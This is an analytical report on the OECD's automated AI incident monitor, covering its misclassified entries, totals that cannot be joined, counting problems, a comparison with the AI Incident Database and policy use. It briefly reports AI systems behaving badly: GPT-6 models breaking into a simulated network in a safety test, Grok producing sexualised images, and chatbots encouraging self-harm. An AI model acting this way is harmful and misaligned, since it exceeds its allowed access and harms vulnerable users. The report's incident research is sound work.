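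Ten incidents are too few to support firm conclusions, and the researchers refined the instructions on the same 10 cases they used for the final result. The pilot also started from reports that editors had already accepted as incidents, so it did not test AIM's harder task of finding incidents among ordinary news. It did show how much the wording of the instructions matters and that experts disagree. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test of AIM would therefore need several reviewers, because one person's label is not a reliable standard.

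### Entries that went wrong

Individual entries cannot give an error rate, but they do show what kinds of mistakes occur. An early example appears in a 2024 paper by AIM's own developers, Grobelnik and colleagues, who searched for incidents in Slovenia and found two. One concerned Microsoft's rising carbon emissions and had no obvious link to the country. An article had compared Microsoft's electricity use with that of a small European country, "beating Slovenia easily", and the software treated the comparison as a location.

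The same paper mentions an entry about Apple developing an "AI personality" to replace its voice assistant, Siri. The entry is product news and describes no obvious harm.

The newer method makes different mistakes. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page listed as a hazard a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit. The generated explanation cites space debris, overheating and the financial risk of using the hardware as collateral for loans. Since debris is a risk with any satellite and loan losses are a risk with any expensive equipment, almost any large AI project would count as a hazard on this reasoning.

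In another entry on the same page, AIM combined two unrelated stories into one incident in the United Kingdom. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network during a British safety test. In the second, attackers used AI to breach real Canadian government networks. The entry's explanation covered only the test and treated entry into the simulated network as harm that had actually occurred. The Canadian attack also had its own entry, which gave the number of people and organisations affected as 4,600.

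Merging records of different incidents can also hide one of them. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore told their own model to keep records apart when in doubt, accepting some duplicates to avoid losing incidents.

Several entries from late November do not clearly separate actual harm from possible harm. AIM labelled SAP's plan to cut at least 10,000 jobs an incident, although the German software company was only considering it. It labelled a JP Morgan forecast that AI could displace up to 24 million jobs a hazard, but neither set of job losses had happened yet. The Pope's warning about military AI was also labelled a hazard, though the weapons could cause harm, not the speech. An entry on data breaches in South Korea, dated 27 November 2026, reported a surge in the first ten months of "2023", which is probably the wrong year.

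Other entries fit the definitions well. On 1 December, AIM recorded the arrest of an Indiana state trooper accused of using an AI licence plate reader to track her ex-husband's car. A local story like this might never reach a database that depends on volunteers to submit articles. The main advantage of an automated system is that it can find such cases quickly.

### The OECD's caveats

The OECD describes AIM in the page's heading as an "automated media discourse monitor" and marks it as a beta version, as it was at its launch in 2023. Each summary and explanation is labeled "AI generated". The OECD warns that AIM may contain errors and omissions, that the OECD does not independently verify information from news outlets, and that the entries do not represent its official views. It expects reported incidents to be only a subset of all incidents, and calls them a "useful starting point" for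 building evidence.

These warnings are fair, but they mostly concern mistakes in the news articles. In the Canadian case, AIM's own software combined two unrelated stories. The explanations beside each entry are more helpful with this kind of error, since a reader can see the reasoning and reject it. That works for someone looking at one case, but not for someone who downloads thousands of entries to draw a chart.

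Grobelnik and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AIM could compare independent sources, use software to detect fake news and add manual checks. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would give AIM some evidence that does not depend on a journalist's description, although rulings often come years after the harm.

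## What the incident counts show and how policymakers use the data

AIM's monthly count of incidents and hazards has been rising. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the count can rise because AI does more harm each time someone uses it, more people use it, or journalists report more of the harm. A change in AIM's software can also raise the count.

### Why AIM's totals cannot be joined

In August 2024 Grobelnik and colleagues reported 12,883 entries, drawn from 70,612 news articles. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page showed 19,533. The OECD changed its detection method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, so the difference of 6,650 is not the number of new incidents and hazards.

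Figures from between those dates suggest that many old entries are gone. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries in about April 2026, only 1,647 more than in August 2024. But according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, AIM averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026. That adds up to about 1,950 new entries in half a year, more than the total grew in 20 months. The OECD must have removed or merged at least 300 old entries, and probably far more, since AIM was also adding entries in the other 14 months.

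From April to early December 2026 the total grew by about 5,000, or roughly 700 a month. Much of the apparent sharp acceleration disappears if Stanford HAI's figures, which it calls "incidents", leave out hazards.

Of the 14,530 entries in the database in April, 5,312 (37%) were hazards, meaning they described harm that had not happened. One news story can produce several hazards. On 4 and 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page gained at least four from fears that AI could weaken encryption, though none reported that anyone had broken the encryption. Two concerned the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, one a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard, and one a research fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

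### Rising count, falling share

On AIM's front page, the OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, as these invented figures show:

| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related news events | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Incidents and hazards | 150 | 360 |
| Incident share | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The incident count more than doubles, but its share of AI news falls by a fifth because other AI news, such as product launches and funding rounds, grows faster. The share helps check whether a rise in incidents merely follows a rise in AI news, but it does not measure safety. If journalists stopped covering funding rounds, the share would rise without any additional harm.

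It is also unclear whether the share has fallen. In January 2026 AIM's developers described it as stable, using the same denominator of all detected AI-related events. The two statements may refer to different periods, but neither comes with a start or end date. Relabelling adds to the uncertainty, because each false alarm the OECD removes from an earlier year lowers that year's share and makes a later fall harder to see.

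### Themes in the OECD's 2026 study

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper published on 16 February 2026, sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD found that some themes have gained share of coverage, some have lost share, and others receive attention intermittently.

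A category described as "declining" may have a falling share of entries but a rising number of cases. Suppose privacy accounts for 30 of 100 entries in one year and 60 of 300 in a later one. Its share has dropped from 30% to 20%, but the number of privacy cases has doubled. A ministry that moved staff away from privacy because of the declining share would be making a mistake.

Fast growth in one theme can reduce the others' share of incidents, so the share for self-driving vehicles could shrink even if they crashed just as often. TIME analyzed incident reports and found that reports of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most cited systems before 2023, but incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined.

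Incident counts also depend on what a database treats as one incident. After an update in late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to an estimate cited by TIME. A database could record this as one incident, one for each victim who came forward, or one for each news story. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved questions, because there is no agreed rule for how many incidents to count when the same failure recurs or affects many people.

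### One harm counted in different ways

Mengesha and colleagues tested how far incident counts can differ from actual risk. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users sought support. AIM does not allow bulk downloads, so they fetched its US chatbot entries in batches of up to 100. They then separately estimated the number of harmful conversations from survey data, web traffic and figures OpenAI published.

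| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | down by almost half |

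The researchers cleaned the data by removing duplicates and articles about chatbots' general behaviour. AIM's raw entries increased almost tenfold, but they estimate that total harm grew by about 70% and that harm per conversation fell.

The estimates are rough because they assume that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, and they rely on OpenAI's own assessment of its models' answers. Companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may behave differently. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation was rising. In the remaining cases the trend was too weak to classify. The gap between 77 entries and three individual cases does not depend on any of these assumptions.

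*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a similar approach for other harms. For self-driving cars, the model divides incidents by the autonomous miles driven in California. For deepfakes, it uses the number of GitHub users who have bookmarked the software to estimate how many tools are in use. It also corrects for reporting delays and uses Google Trends to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. The Observatory already publishes data from GitHub and Google Trends, so the OECD could try a similar method with AIM.

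### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, also shows an increase. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, after staying below 100 a year until 2022. AIM's peak of 435 in January 2026 was higher than the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025.

Part of the difference comes from how each database finds its cases. AIM searches the news automatically in many languages, whereas the AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly submit articles they happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Its editors then check each case. Stanford HAI says this produces better records but slower additions, with a bias towards English-language media and prominent cases. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in AIM. The scope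 also differs, because the AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, while AIM labels them hazards.

Human editors can also create misleading patterns. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, one of the database's editors, had noticed AI-generated media around an election there and decided to search earlier local coverage. He warns that the cluster does not measure how often harm occurs in Kosovo. But the search preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored, and AIM has no editor who could decide to do such a search.

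The two databases probably draw on many of the same news reports, so the rise in both does not confirm that harm is increasing. If journalists become more interested in AI failures, both counts will go up.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most types of harm. This reasonably supports using AIM's incident entries, but not its hazard entries, to gauge scale. It is less helpful for trends, since a minimum can rise just because reporting improves.

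### Which harms reach the news

Before AIM can count an incident, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and record it. The record has to reach someone who publishes it, AIM has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the OECD's definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these stages as a funnel in which biases multiply. If 80% of cases passed each of the six stages, 26% would reach the database, but fewer than 2% would if only half passed each stage.

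A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is likely to appear in the incident counts. The researchers describe a case that is unlikely to appear, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system.

What gets through also depends on the country. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify 12,385 English-language articles about negative effects of AI. The articles came from six countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered three types of risk:

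| | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Coverage also differed by political leaning. Among US outlets, 36.1% of articles from right-wing sources covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-wing ones. The two groups often covered different problems within that category. Right-wing outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets covered mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. A chart that combined these stories under one heading would hide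 that difference.

The study has limits as a guide to AIM. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they selected, partly because of paywalls, and they looked only at English-language news. They also studied coverage of risks in general, including predictions as well as actual events. Some of the differences between countries may reflect real differences in harm, but when a government compares its AIM figures with a neighbour's, part of the difference comes from how the two countries' newspapers cover AI.

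### How policymakers use the data

Most of the evidence on policy use is about how the OECD and its partners intend the data to be used. Grobelnik and colleagues expect policymakers to follow incidents in real time, sort them by severity, industry and type of harm, and write rules that reduce the risks. They also list developers, lawyers and advocacy groups as potential users.

The OECD's common reporting framework has a similar purpose. Its 29 criteria for describing an incident should help policymakers identify high-risk systems and assess current and emerging risks (OECD, 2025). AIM fills in some of the criteria automatically, but news articles are a weaker source of technical details. Sidhu and colleagues explain that finding the cause of an incident may require logs of what users and the system did, along with records of later design changes, and journalists seldom have access to either.

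There is also evidence that people outside the OECD read the data. Stanford HAI uses AIM alongside the AI Incident Database in its annual report. NRAT, a Ukrainian national repository, has publicised the 2026 study, and the OECD listed the study among the documents for one of its own events. The OECD also presented the live jobs and skills charts at its public session in February 2021. These citations and presentations show that the figures reached an audience, but not that anyone acted on them.

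The clearest practical use of the data is inside the OECD, where the expert group checked its definition of an incident and the reporting framework against AIM. That definition may matter more to policy than the counts. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by nearly the same four types of harm but sets higher thresholds, such as death or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies must report such disruption within two days, a death within 10, and other serious incidents within 15. The OECD published its definition in May 2024 and the EU adopted its law the following month, so the similarity does not establish that one copied the other or that EU legislators relied on AIM's counts.

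Because of the higher thresholds, regulators also cannot use AIM to predict how many reports they will receive. Grobelnik and colleagues cite an analysis in which 96% of incidents involved non-physical harm, and many of those would fall below the EU's thresholds. California's law is narrower still and covers only "critical safety incidents" at developers of the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury.

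Even with these laws, databases built from news will remain the main public record of AI incidents for some time. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU authorities have no duty to combine the reports they receive or share them with the public, and that the laws in California and New York do not require publication either. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required companies to report AI incidents as such.

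None of the uses described here is a law, budget or enforcement decision shown to be based on AIM's figures. Governments can also respond to a particular incident without trend data. TIME reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok because of the sexualised images and that Britain's media regulator opened an investigation.

Trend data would be more useful for slower decisions, such as which industry a regulator should inspect first. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, only 11 of them in government or civil society, and 95% of the 44 said they would use other people's analyses of incident trends if the methods were sound. To show that a decision depended on AIM, a government would have to name the indicator, give the date of the data and explain how the figure affected its choice, in something like a published impact assessment.
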